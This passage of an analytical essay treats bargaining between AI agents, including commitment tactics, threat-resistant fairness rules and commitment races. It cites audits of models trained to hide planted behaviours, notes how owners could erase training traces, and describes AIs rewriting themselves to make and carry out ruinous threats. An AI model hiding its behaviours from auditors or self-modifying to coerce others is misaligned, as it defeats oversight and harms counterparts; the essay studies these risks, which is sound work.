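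This method requires Alice to know that Bob has changed and what he used to want, which may be hard to establish. It also penalises honest changes. An agent might take on a project that really needs 8 units, and its earlier values would then be a poor guide to what it now loses by getting 5. A successor built to be a hard bargainer has no earlier values, so Alice would have to use its builder's values instead. The lottery doesn't require any of this history, so she has good reason to offer it first and look into Bob's past only if he turns it down.

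### Standards that ignore threats

Bob's earlier values don't determine what counts as the disagreement outcome. He can keep the same values and still change that outcome by finding a way to hurt Alice. Game theorists distinguish fixed threats, where the situation determines what happens without a deal, from variable threats, where each side chooses how it would retaliate.

*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) deals with variable threats between two players who can pay each other. Its solution, the cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value, gives each player half of the largest total they could achieve together, adjusted for relative strength. The adjustment is based on a hypothetical contest in which each player tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. Half of the stronger player's winning margin is added to its share and taken from the weaker player's.

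In their example, two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport, where they can sell 40 hot dogs, and a beach, where they can sell 100. One earns $1 per hot dog and the other $2, and if they choose the same place they share the customers. Together they earn the most, $240, if the more profitable seller takes the beach and the other takes the airport. In the contest, both would go to the beach and earn $100 and $50, a margin of $50. The CoCo value is therefore $120 + $25 = $145 for the more profitable seller and $120 − $25 = $95 for the other. To reach these values, the seller at the beach pays the other $55.

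This seems reasonable for hot dogs, but a player can also win the contest by being good at causing harm. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* points out that a player who acquires a free way to do $1,000 of damage can demand $500 for not using it. Agents who agreed to divide things by the CoCo value would therefore have a reason to keep inventing worse weapons, even if nobody ever used them.

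Kalai and Kalai showed that only the CoCo value satisfies a list of axioms, so any alternative has to break at least one of them. Diffractor gives up the axiom that having more options never lowers a player's value. In Chicken, for example, a driver whose car came without a steering wheel would do worse if someone installed one, because the opponent could then demand that the driver swerve some of the time.

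Diffractor's first alternative was to require each side's fallback to be its best response if talks broke down, and then to split the gains from agreement evenly. Bob couldn't threaten to do something he would never want to do. However, there are usually many such pairs of fallbacks and no obvious way to choose among them. A commenter added that this rule would give agents an extra reason to change their preferences before bargaining, because if Bob came to enjoy hurting Alice, hurting her would be his best response.

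#### The ROSE value

Diffractor's later proposal is the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". It treats the players as moving in a random order. The first player picks an action, assumes the second will do whatever is best for itself, and pays it just enough to do what maximises their total payoff instead. The second player then offers to move to the best outcome overall, guarantees the first what it could have secured, and keeps the rest. Each player's ROSE value is its average payoff over the two orders.

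A weapon that Bob can fire without loss to himself is useless here. Firing it shrinks Alice's fallback and the total by the same amount, so he can't extract any more from her than before.

Bob's usual tactic is different, because it hurts Alice only if she doesn't give in. To compare the two solutions, suppose that Alice can either insist on 5 or settle for 2, that side payments are possible, and that everyone counts in units:

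| Bob's position | Bob's CoCo value | Bob's ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| He can only be flexible | 5 | 5 |
| He acquires a free way to destroy 6 units of Alice's | 8 | 5 |
| He acquires the option of binding himself to take 8 | 5 | 6.5 |
| He has already bound himself to take 8 | 5 | 8 |

The CoCo value gives Bob nothing for the option of binding himself, because a conflict would leave both sides with 0 and so wouldn't put him ahead. The ROSE value does reward that option. When Bob goes first, he binds himself, Alice's best reply gets her 2, and he can claim the other 8. When Alice goes first, she insists on 5, leaving him 5. His average across the two orders is 6.5.

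Diffractor concedes that the ROSE value is resistant to threats but not immune to them. A conditional threat still benefits the threatener, but only in proportion to what they would gain by carrying it out. If Bob could make himself 10 units better off by doing something that made Alice 100 units worse off, she would give him about 10 units not to do it. If both sides develop such threats, the result is roughly what they would get by tossing a coin to decide who gets their way. Diffractor later reported a candidate that provably avoids the problem but still needs a lot of work.

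The last row is a bigger worry for Alice. The axiom that Diffractor gave up also stops players from gaining by throwing options away, as Bob does. If she calculates the ROSE value after he has bound himself, she treats his rigidity like the missing steering wheel and lets him have 8. She does better to calculate it from the options he had beforehand, for the same reason that she might use his earlier values. The CoCo value would still give Bob 5, but he would have to transfer 3 units to her, and a careful Bob has ruled that out too. She would know his demand was unfair but would still have to decide whether to refuse it.

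### More than one standard looks fair

So far the Nash solution has set the odds of the lottery, but other rules have good arguments behind them. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which Kıbrıs also describes, gives each side the same fraction of the best it could get from a deal the other would accept. It drops Nash's condition about options disappearing. In its place it requires that a side never lose when the range of possible deals grows without improving the other side's best one, and the Nash solution violates this. A third possibility is to toss a coin for who gets their favourite outcome, which is also what the ROSE approach recommends when Bob wants 8 or nothing:

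| Standard | Chance that Bob gets 8 | Average units (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 62.5% | 5, 5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 55.6% | 5.6, 4.4 |
| Coin toss for the favourite outcome | 50% | 6, 4 |

Before Bob changed his values, all three rules gave each side 5 units on average. None lets him gain from the change, so Alice could safely adopt any of them here. But if she insists on odds of 55.6% and he insists on 62.5%, they may fight over which rule is fair, even though both rules are respectable.

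Utilities have no common scale, so an agent can't choose a split by asking which one benefits both sides equally. In one of Nash's examples, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill's utility rises by 12 and Jack's by 5. This doesn't mean that Bill gains more than twice as much, because doubling all of Jack's numbers would represent the same preferences.

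Rules that compare the two agents' utilities are easy for Bob to manipulate. Under a rule that equalises gains, he could make himself care half as much about each unit and would then get 6.67 of the 10 units. Under a rule that maximises total utility, he could make himself care twice as much and would get all 10.

Alice can avoid all this by counting units and insisting on half of them. Bob can't change that standard by changing what he wants. But an equal split of units works less well when the stake has several parts that the two value differently. If Bill and Jack had each taken half of everything, they would have lost most of the gains from trading. The CoCo and ROSE values handle mixed stakes better, but they need a currency that both sides value in proportion to its amount, and two AI agents with unusual goals may not have one.

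Asking which norm would survive in practice doesn't single out one rule either. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, looks for the norms that are easiest for a society to sustain when its members can impose other outcomes at a cost. The answer can be the Nash solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution or an equal split of the money, depending on the assumptions about technology.

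One result does favour the Nash solution. Kıbrıs describes a game, due to van Damme, in which each side names a bargaining rule. If the two rules disagree, neither side may receive more than its own rule gave it, and both rules are applied again to the remaining deals, as often as necessary. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both sides to name the Nash solution. Two agents who expected to argue about fairness in this way could therefore settle on it in advance. They would still have to agree on whose utilities to use, and whether to use Bob's old ones or his new ones.

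## Telling manufactured indivisibility from the genuine kind

All these policies treat Bob's demand for 8 units as a tactic, but refusing deters nothing if he really needs all 8, for instance to run a program that won't work with less computing power. To accept demands like this and refuse the ones Bob has engineered, Alice needs to define the difference and have a way to check which kind she faces.

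### Boulders, animals and envoys

Defenders of graded refusal say that Alice should treat a stone with a demand painted on it the same way as a negotiator making that demand, even though the stone can't respond to her policy. In an online debate about the rule, a critic asked these defenders what they would do if a boulder rolled toward their car. Drivers swerve for boulders, and also for animals too simple to predict what drivers do. But if responders give way to boulders and animals, agents gain by making themselves resemble them, or by never modelling anyone else.

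The defenders answered that a driver's choice should depend on whether swerving brings more boulders. Natural boulders roll downhill just as often whatever drivers do, so a driver should get out of the way. If somebody pushes boulders down the hill, or turns into one, because drivers swerve, the driver should hold course. This applies whether the pusher predicted this particular driver or just expected drivers in general to give way. For agents that can turn into animals drivers can't tell from real ones, one defender suggested tranquillising the animals some of the time, which is graded refusal again and means that some real animals get tranquillised too.

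Another participant pointed out that Bob can send a boulder instead of becoming one. Companies do this when they hire customer service staff to send people away with nothing and never pass a call upward. The reply was that the agent who matters is the one who sent the envoy, because that agent gains when callers give up. By the same reasoning, if Bob builds a successor that is unable to compromise, it counts as a boulder he sent, however sincere it is.

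### Would Bob have done it anyway?

A simpler test from the same debate is whether carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off than never having made it. If not, the threat is a promise to do what suits them anyway, like the bank's warning to a homeowner who has stopped paying the mortgage.

This test works for the bank but fails for Bob. He has rewritten himself to prefer conflict to any deal below 8, so turning down 5 no longer leaves him worse off by his own standards, and his threat qualifies as a promise under the test. The defenders therefore added the condition that nobody gave the agent that preference in order to win concessions. In effect, Alice has to apply the test to whoever decided to make Bob rigid, as of the time they made that decision.

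Courts face a similar problem when someone threatens to break a contract unless the other side agrees to new terms. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, proposes asking what that person would have done if they had been unable to make the threat. If they would have broken the contract anyway, they are giving a warning, and both sides gain from it because without it the contract would be broken. If they would have kept the contract, the threat is "contrived", and courts shouldn't enforce the new terms.

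On this test, a contrived threat can be credible. A supplier might take on debt, or let its costs rise, until fulfilling the contract is no longer profitable. Its threat to stop deliveries is then sincere, but it would never have created the problem without the prospect of using it as leverage. Elhauge contrasts this with Schelling's definition of a warning, which depends on the person's interests immediately before they speak. By that definition, someone who has already bound himself is only giving a warning. Elhauge's test applies to his situation before he bound himself. Alice would therefore ask whether Bob would have made himself unable to accept 5 if no responder could ever have learned of it.

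Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2004), in *The Law of Duress and the Economics of Credible Threats*, take the opposite view, that enforcement should depend only on whether the threat is credible. If courts won't enforce deals made under a credible threat, the threatener will refuse to deal, and the threatened party will end up worse off. This is the causal reasoner's argument for taking the 2 units. Elhauge replies that the law should aim to stop people making such threats. The two sides disagree less about Bob, because according to Elhauge, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar would make an exception for people who, like Bob, took steps to make their threats more credible.

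A party with a real need can still inflate its demand. Elhauge discusses a supplier who has agreed to sell metal castings at 50 cents each. The price of metal rises, and the supplier refuses to deliver for less than 75 cents, although rivals facing the same metal prices charge 55 (with several months' delay). The supplier may really be unable to deliver at 50, but the demand for 75 is contrived because a smaller increase would have been enough. If Alice has confirmed that Bob needs 6 units and he demands 8, she can discourage the exaggeration by always accepting a demand for 6 but accepting a demand for 8 just under 75% of the time, so that demanding 8 gets him slightly less than 6 on average.

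### Rigidity that nobody planned

The debate suggests that Bob's rigidity is manufactured if it exists because someone expected it to influence the responder. This test is clear enough when Bob edits his own values, but most AI agents get their values from somewhere else.

Suppose a developer trains an agent never to yield under pressure, so that users can't talk it into doing harm. The agent turns out to be just as stubborn about dividing computing power. The developer would have trained it this way even if it never had to bargain with anyone, so its stubbornness is genuine. But then Bob's owner picks this agent to deal with Alice because it won't give way. That choice is a commitment tactic even though the training wasn't, so Alice has to find out why this agent was chosen as well as how it became stubborn.

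Selection is an even harder case. Imagine a company that releases a thousand agents with random bargaining habits and each month makes more copies of those that earned the most. Nobody expects stubbornness to influence Alice, and nobody may even notice that some of the agents are stubborn. But the stubborn agents will multiply if responders give in and die out if they refuse. Under a literal reading of the criterion, Alice should treat these agents like boulders, even though refusing would reduce their numbers.

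A comment on *implicit extortion* defines extortion without referring to intentions. If you are worse off when others expect you to pay, it is extortion, and if you are better off, it is trade. Elhauge's test also ignores purposes and depends only on what would have happened otherwise. Both suggest a better test for Alice, which is whether she would meet fewer agents like this one if responders were known to refuse. An updateless agent makes the same comparison when it chooses a policy. Natural boulders and real needs pass this test because refusal would not make them rarer, but Bob, his envoy and the stubborn agents produced by selection all fail it.

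The improved criterion is harder to apply because it depends on how many stubborn agents there would have been if responders had been firmer. No document records that, whereas an email might reveal what a developer intended. The answer may also be a matter of degree, since some of the thousand agents would have been stubborn and stayed in use anyway.

### What it costs to refuse the wrong agents

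Suppose first that Alice can't tell genuine cases from fakes. In a fake, Bob could have used 5 units but bound himself to 8. The rule for graded refusal lets Alice accept demands for 8 at most 5/8 of the time, so at least 3/8 of genuine cases end in conflict. On average, Alice then loses 0.75 units per genuine case, and the agent with the real need loses 3.

Now suppose she has a check that catches a fraction *q* of fakes, and she refuses every demand it flags. If she accepts the rest with probability *p*, a fake earns 8(1 − *q*)*p* on average. Faking doesn't pay as long as

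*p* ≤ 5 / (8(1 − *q*))

If the check catches 20% of fakes, she can accept 78% of the demands that pass. If it catches more than 37.5%, she can accept all of them. So a check that misses most fakes can still deter all faking, provided anyone it catches gets nothing.

The table assumes that 20% of counterparts really need 8, and that the rest fake if it pays and otherwise split the stake evenly:

| Alice's policy toward demands for 8 | Genuine cases that end in conflict | Alice's average |
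|---|---|---|
| Accept all of them | 0% | 2.00 |
| Refuse all of them | 100% | 4.00 |
| Accept about 5/8 at random | 37.5% | 4.25 |
| Refuse those flagged by a check that catches half of fakes and no genuine cases | 0% | 4.40 |
| Refuse those flagged by a check that catches half of fakes and 10% of genuine cases | 10% | 4.36 |

Alice does only slightly better with the check than by refusing at random. Most of the benefit goes to agents with real needs, who would otherwise lose 8 units in 37.5% of cases, so they have a good reason to help pay for it.

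She can improve on the last row by refusing flagged demands only three quarters of the time. Fakes still fail 3/8 of the time, and conflict in genuine cases falls to 7.5%. In general, if a check flags a fraction *f* of genuine cases and a fraction *q* of fakes, with *q* at least 3/8, she needs to refuse only (3/8)(*f*/*q*) of the genuine cases. A check that catches fewer than 3/8 of fakes also helps if it flags fakes more often than genuine cases.

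All this assumes that Bob is really bound, since a bluffer whom Alice catches could still fall back on an even split.

### When Alice can't see clearly what she is accepting

So far Alice has known exactly what accepting would give her. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) studies a responder who doesn't. A claimant takes some share of a resource. The responder sees only a noisy signal of how much, then either accepts or starts a conflict that leaves both with nothing. The claimant can also take so much that the responder would be better off fighting. One of Wolitzky's examples is China's building on disputed islands, where other governments can't be sure whether an installation is civilian or military.

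The responder can't accept everything, because the claimant would then take more than the whole resource. In every equilibrium where agreement is possible, the claimant takes exactly the whole resource, which leaves the responder indifferent between accepting and fighting. In the best such equilibrium, the responder accepts when the signal is below a cutoff and fights when it is above. Some conflict therefore happens by bad luck, even though the resource is divisible and each side knows what the other wants.

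Noisier signals lead to more conflict. In Wolitzky's worked example, doubling the noise cuts the chance of agreement from 70% to 38%. The claimant bears the whole loss, since the responder gets nothing on average either way, so the claimant would prefer a clearer signal. But saying "I took only a little" doesn't help, because a claimant who took a lot would say the same.

This applies directly if Bob's terms are hard to interpret, such as when they come as a long contract or as control over shared software. It applies only by analogy to his reasons for being rigid, because Alice can know that she would get 2 without knowing why he is rigid. Another result is that a responder in repeated dealings can deter aggressive claims if both sides see the same signal, but a large class of strategies cannot deter them if only the responder sees it. This suggests that Alice should show Bob what her checks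 found.

Suspicion can also block good deals when the proposer is mostly honest. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) gives an example in which a proposer privately sees eight possible policies and offers one. The responder can evaluate the offer only a quarter of the time, and otherwise has to guess whether the proposer picked it at her expense. In equilibrium, 84% of offers would benefit both sides, but the responder accepts only 34% of all offers because she accepts 17% of those she can't evaluate. If she accepted more of them, the proposer would pick selfish policies more often. Ali and colleagues find that both sides can gain when the responder is better informed, mainly because she accepts more of the good offers.

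### What an AI's past could show

How well Alice could check an AI agent in practice depends on how it is built. If Bob runs on ordinary readable code, she might find a rule that rejects anything below 8, and she would then know that he is bound but not why. Most current agents are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training, so she would have to look at how those numbers changed.

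#### Which model came from which

Alice might start by finding out whether Bob is a modified version of a more flexible agent. Developers can state on a model-sharing site which model theirs came from, but this is optional and nobody verifies it. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) tests a way to infer which model came from which without seeing the models' weights. Further training on a set of examples makes a model assign them higher probability, and models derived from it inherit much of the increase. By comparing these probabilities across models, the method identified the correct parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing in a family of seven models.

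However, Ogawa and colleagues assumed that the verifier knows every task used in training and has access to every model in the family. Bob's owner could violate both assumptions by keeping the bargaining data secret and deleting the flexible version. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) addresses false claims about a model's origin more directly, by checking whether changes in its parameters fit the changes in its knowledge. Even a correct family tree would show Alice only that someone changed Bob, and she would still need to know the purpose of the change.

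#### What the change was about

If Alice has both versions of Bob, she can learn a good deal about the change. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' internal activity on the first few words of unrelated text before and after narrow training. The differences pointed to the subject of the training. An AI investigator with this information identified the specific details of the training over 30 times better than one that could only question the models. Narrow training on hard bargaining might leave a similar trace. But mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces, and anyone who wants to hide them could easily do the same.

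Even complete and honest training records can fail to reveal a trait. In the same experiments, one model learned to love cats from training data that contained only sequences of numbers. The records would have shown only those numbers, but comparing the model's activity before and after training brought up the word "cat". Bob's owner could perhaps pass on stubbornness in the same way, so Alice would want to inspect the model as well as the records.

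Cryptography could at least make the records trustworthy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviews methods a developer could use to prove facts about training without revealing the data, for instance that the data excluded a certain kind of harmful material. A developer might similarly prove that it trained Bob before anyone assigned him to negotiate, or that he has not changed since. Such proofs would rule out late tampering, but they wouldn't show why his owner chose him.

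#### How many fakes an audit would catch

Audits of models with hidden habits give a rough idea of the catch rate. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, in 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses. It found the behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation and 58% with the best additional tool, which used another model to write varied prompts.

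Alice needs to catch at least 37.5% of fakes to accept every demand that passes, and these figures fall on either side of that threshold. At 35.5%, she could still accept about 97% of the demands that pass. The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so a current model might do better.

But every model in the benchmark had something to hide, so the results don't show how often the investigator would accuse an innocent one. Success also varied widely. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but helped little with those that had learned from demonstrations and then received the stronger training against confessing. Bob's owner can choose the method that is hardest to detect, so the catch rate for well-hidden fakes is what matters to Alice.

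Finding a behaviour is easier than finding its origin. Alice already knows that Bob insists on 8, but an innocent agent with a real need would insist on it too. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) comes closer to comparing against innocent models. Its method retrains between 3% and 25% of a model's parameters toward a suspected behaviour, which brings the behaviour out more strongly in models that already have it. This shows which models have the behaviour, but not whether someone planted it or it arose naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that audit results vary with how the behaviour was trained in, and that success with planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones.

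#### Putting the burden on Bob

Alice may do better to examine Bob's need than his history. Elhauge notes that under contract law, a party usually needs an objective reason to change the terms, and anger doesn't count because people can fake it or work themselves into it. Alice could likewise ignore what Bob wants and look for something outside him that fails without 8 units, such as the program in the opening example. She would still have to check that he didn't start the program to create the need, perhaps by asking whether it would have been worth running if he had expected to get only 5.

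Bob also knows more about his past than she does. If he has a real need, he gains by opening his records, so a refusal to open them counts against him. Ekmekci and Zhang (2021), in *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities*, model a similar situation, in which some bargainers have evidence for their demands, others are bluffing, and a court can tell which is which. In their model, a player who could go to court but doesn't can look less justified as time passes. But if both players can get to court very quickly, there may be equilibria in which neither ever builds a reputation for having a real case, and the dispute drags on indefinitely.

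An honest Bob may also have reasons to keep his records closed. They might contain trade secrets or his owner's private data, or show an attacker how to manipulate him. An agent built on someone else's model may have no records to show. If Alice treats all such agents as fakes, she will again refuse genuine cases. She could instead accept their demands just under 5/8 of the time, and always accept demands from agents that pass a check.

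A check, like refusal itself, deters Bob only if he knows about it in time. But the more he knows about how it works, the more easily his owner can train him to pass it. Alice could announce how often the check catches fakes and keep the method secret, though Bob would then have to trust her figure.

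## What happens when both sides refuse to adapt

Every policy so far deters Bob only if he lowers his demand when he learns how Alice will respond. But he may ignore her policy, just as she ignores his commitment.

Two completely rigid agents agree at once if each insists on 5 out of 10. They fail to reach a deal only if their demands add up to more than 10. This can happen because they sincerely disagree about what is fair, or because each committed to a large demand before it could see what the other had done.

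### Sincere disagreement about fairness

Suppose Alice thinks a 5-5 split is fair, but Bob honestly believes he is due 6, perhaps because he did more of the work. If both use flat refusal, they get nothing, although they disagree about only 1 unit. If Alice uses graded refusal, she accepts his demand with probability just under 5/6, so they lose about a sixth of the value on average.

More generally, let *a* now be the amount Alice thinks she is due and *b* the amount Bob thinks he is due. By her standard he deserves 10 − *a*, so she accepts his demand for *b* with a probability of at most (10 − *a*)/*b*. The chance of conflict is then

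(*a* + *b* − 10) / *b*

The top line is the amount that both of them claim. The table shows how quickly the losses grow:

| Alice thinks she is due | Bob thinks he is due | Chance of conflict | Average units (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 5, 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 17% | 3.33, 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 33% | 2.67, 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 57% | 1.29, 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 75% | 0.50, 2 |

If each thinks it deserves 8, they lose three quarters of the value. Bob's average payoff is always what Alice thinks he deserves, so when he makes the demand, most of the loss from the disagreement falls on her. He also has little reason to move toward her view, because in the last row he averages 2 whether he demands 8 or 2, apart from the small penalty Alice adds to make greed unprofitable.

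Two reasonable standards of fairness usually differ by less than this. When Bob wanted 8 units or nothing, the Nash solution gave him a 62.5% chance of getting them and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gave him 55.6%. If Bob insists on the Nash solution and Alice is a graded refuser who uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, she accepts eight times out of nine. They lose 11% of the value, whereas two flat refusers would lose all of it.

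The losses could be much worse if the agents also punish each other. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) imagines two AIs that think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. They meet many years later and end up in all-out war, although both only meant to defend themselves.

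### The race to commit first

Kokotajlo mainly tries to explain why agents would lock in such policies before thinking them through. The argument is about agents that consider only the future consequences of their options, not how those options arose. They give in to credible threats, as Alice does when she takes 2 units because the alternative is 0. They also make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in, so Kokotajlo calls them both bullies and cowards. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does.

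An agent of this kind gives way to the commitments it knows about when it decides, so who commits "first" depends on what each agent knows, not on the date. If Bob binds himself on Monday and Alice binds herself on Tuesday without having heard about it, committing earlier doesn't help him. But if she can work out on Sunday what he will do, she may give way before he does anything. This is why an agent may want to settle its policy after only a few seconds of thought. Agents would do better if they all learned more before committing, but each one gains by committing early.

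Kokotajlo argues that AI agents might carry out ruinous threats even though people rarely do, because people mostly can't bind themselves this firmly. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. A toddler can't follow through on that threat, but an AI agent might be able to follow through on a similar one by changing its code. Concern for its reputation may also restrain it less, for instance if it doesn't expect to meet many other powerful agents.

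Another objection is that there is no hurry. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, argues that an agent has only two deadlines, neither of them close. It must settle its policy before it reads the other agents' commitments by simulating them, and before its own reasoning becomes so long that they can't simulate it. Until then, it could take its time studying bargaining and put off looking at any particular agent. The post's author later reported a flaw in the argument that may be fatal. Even if the argument is sound, it only rules out careless commitments, and Alice and Bob could still make incompatible demands after each thinking for a thousand years.

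### Bob can use Alice's own argument

DiGiovanni's point about updateless agents, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, applies to the other policies too, because Bob can reason about Alice's refusal the same way she reasons about his commitment. If he lowered his demand for every responder who insisted on 5, responders would have a reason to insist. So he demands 8 whatever they have committed to, expecting many of them to accept a demand they cannot change.

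Bob can also use graded refusal. If he thinks 8 is his fair share, he can turn down Alice's requests for 5 just often enough that she would do at least as well by accepting his standard. Each policy is meant to make the other side change its standard, but neither side does. If Bob demands 8 and Alice uses graded refusal with her own standard, they fight 37.5% of the time.

A policy of refusing can't by itself ensure that Bob will be the one who adapts. That doesn't make conflict inevitable, and DiGiovanni doesn't claim that it does. In 2026 DiGiovanni sharpened the argument by asking why agents that can make credible, conditional commitments wouldn't always coordinate. They could do so in three obvious ways, but each can fail.

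#### Looking first

Alice could read Bob's program before choosing her own, for example on a trusted server where he has registered it, and then always choose a demand compatible with his. But Bob can foresee this and include a clause that demands more from anyone who read his program before locking in their own. An agent that looked probably did so to make its demand compatible with his, so it will probably accept a larger demand from him. If he can't write such a clause, he can watch the server and lock in a high demand once she has looked.

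Suppose Alice is certain to get 2 units if she looks. As with flat refusal, insisting on 5 without looking is better on average if she thinks it has more than a 40% chance of working. She may therefore knowingly accept an almost 60% risk of conflict because the safe option is so poor.

#### Backing down only if the demands collide

Alice could instead choose a program that asks for 5, checks whether this would collide with Bob's demand, and settles for 2 if it would. This avoids conflict without her having to look at anything in advance. But it gives Bob a reason to add a clause that demands 8 from any program that lowers its demands after a collision, and Alice's precaution then guarantees that she gets 2.

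Safe Pareto improvements, which change how agents bargain so that no side ends up worse off, aim to soften collisions without creating this incentive.

#### Reasoning alike

If Alice and Bob ran exactly the same decision procedure on the same information, he would choose whatever she chose. If both demanded 8, they would get nothing, and if both demanded 5, they would get 5 each, so she would demand 5 and expect him to do the same.

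As DiGiovanni pointed out about updateless agents, two agents can follow the same decision theory and still reason differently. Becoming more capable won't necessarily make them reason alike, because what works in bargaining depends on the other bargainers. An agent that has mostly dealt with conceders will have learned to ask for more than an agent that has mostly dealt with refusers.

However, Alice doesn't need to be sure that Bob reasons as she does. Suppose she thinks that his choice will match hers with probability *s*, and that otherwise he will stay flexible, the case in which a large demand is most tempting. Binding herself to 8 gives her 8(1 − *s*) on average, and staying flexible gives her 5, so she should stay flexible if *s* is above 3/8. But both of them must be willing to treat the similarity of their reasoning as a reason for acting, and a causal reasoner won't do that. And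 if Bob expects Alice to give in, he has an incentive to make his reasoning as unlike hers as he can.

### Why collisions may still be uncommon

DiGiovanni accepts that the two sides differ in one important way, because more agents will agree to a fair demand than to an unfair one. Suppose that 10% of counterparts have bound themselves to demanding 8, 40% insist on 5, and the other 50% give in to any demand. A demand for 5 succeeds with everyone except the first group and earns 4.5 on average. A demand for 8 succeeds only with those who give in, and earns 4 on average. Among the counterparts who have not bound themselves to 8, demanding 5 earns more than demanding 8 if over 3/8 insist on 5, which is the same threshold as for flat refusal.

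This reply has the advantage that Bob only has to believe that enough agents are like Alice, without looking at her policy or responding to it. DiGiovanni expects aggressive demands to be unusual partly for this reason, and adds that evolution tends to favour a preference for symmetric fairness. But AI systems may have very different values from ours, and one that doesn't mind conflict much may still think an aggressive demand is worth the risk.

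Some defenders of graded refusal expect all sufficiently capable agents to avoid this outcome. They find it suspicious that two superintelligent agents would have no better option than destroying most of what they both want. They argue that such agents would bargain in a way that gives nobody a reason to try to outwit the others by ignoring them.

This may be right about the most capable agents, but nobody has produced a decision theory from which such behaviour follows, though people have looked for one since at least 2009. Agents may also have to bargain over something important long before they are that capable. Even very capable agents could all decide to be fair and still disagree about what is fair, especially when their positions aren't symmetric.

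Alice can respond more constructively by designing her policy so that Bob benefits from reading it. Her program could first try to agree with his on a joint plan that both consider fair. If that fails, it keeps his average payoff slightly below what he would have got under her standard, and maximizes hers within that limit. Bob then does best by playing fair with her and making it easy for her to see that he will. This removes his reason for not reading her policy, because her program never demands more from someone just for having read it.

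This seems to be the best of the replies, because it addresses the incentive to look away. The difficulty is getting Bob to believe it. DiGiovanni describes a similar problem with Yudkowsky's proposal that agents should exchange gradually worse offers until they meet. Bob may suspect that once Alice knows a damaging conflict is ruled out, she will start with a larger demand than she would otherwise have risked. If he also expects her to back down without the procedure, he won't take part in it.

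Alice can promise not to demand more if the other agent takes part than she would if he stayed out. He can't observe what she would have demanded in that case, so this promise is harder to verify than an ordinary promise about what she will do.

Even if Bob believes her, he may write the same kind of program with his own standard of fairness. The two then sincerely disagree again, with losses like those in the table. This is still a large improvement if their standards are close.

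### What the formal models predict

In an influential 1982 model by the economist Vincent Crawford, two bargainers try to bind themselves by announcing their demands simultaneously. If the demands are incompatible, each privately learns how much it would lose by backing down and then decides whether to do so. If both hold firm, neither gets anything.

*Bargaining with uncertain commitment* (Dutta, 2011) analyzes a simplified version in which a bargainer who backs down loses either nothing or more than the whole stake is worth. The probability of the larger loss is *q*. For every value of *q* strictly between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which each side demands a share of (1 + *q*)/2. If *q* is 0.4, each demands 7 of the 10 units. They reach no deal when both would lose the larger amount by backing down, which happens 16% of the time, and each gets 4.2 units on average.

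When *q* is below one half, every equilibrium involves some risk of conflict. When it is high, the bargainers can usually settle on compatible demands, so firmer commitments can mean less conflict. This is because a bargainer who asks for more than half gains if the other side can back down but loses if both are stuck. That is a bad gamble when commitments usually hold, but when they seldom hold, the risk of loss is small and both sides are tempted to take it.

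#### Why both sides might demand everything

*Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007) reaches a bleaker conclusion about negotiators who can make irrevocable commitments at a small cost. In equilibrium, either one side gets the entire surplus or both behave alike and conflict is very likely. In a version published in 2008, an attempt to commit succeeds only with probability *q*. Both sides then always make the attempt, and conflict follows whenever both succeed, with probability *q*², or 64% if *q* is 0.8.

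Suppose Alice and Bob each lose almost nothing by trying to commit. If neither is bound, they split the stake evenly. If only one is bound, the other takes whatever is left.

1. Binding yourself to 5 or less is never worth the cost. If the other side is flexible or asks for 5, you would get at least 5 anyway. If it has bound itself to more, you turn a poor deal into a conflict.
2. That leaves only demands above 5, and any two of these collide. A demand for 6 is therefore as dangerous as a demand for all 10, but earns less when it works.
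3. If the other side has bound itself to take all 10, you get nothing by staying flexible, so you lose almost nothing by being bound too. If its attempt has failed, being bound gets you 10 instead of 5. You should therefore make the attempt.

With *q* at 0.8, Alice and Bob average 1.8 units each, though they could have had 5 by leaving the device alone.

If attempts never fail, the third step no longer works, because an agent that is sure the other has bound itself would rather avoid the cost of binding itself too. One side can therefore end up with everything. But if the two behave alike and an attempt costs 0.05 units, each binds itself 99% of the time, and they fight in 98% of cases. A lower cost makes a fight even more likely.

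These results depend heavily on how much the demands leave for the other side. If both could demand only 8, each would have 2 units to lose by colliding. Ignoring the small cost of an attempt, and assuming that both sides behave alike, the chances of conflict would be:

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Conflict if each demands all 10 | Conflict if each demands 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16% | 16% |
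| 60% | 36% | 36% |
| 80% | 64% | 36% |
| 100% | Nearly 100% | 36% |

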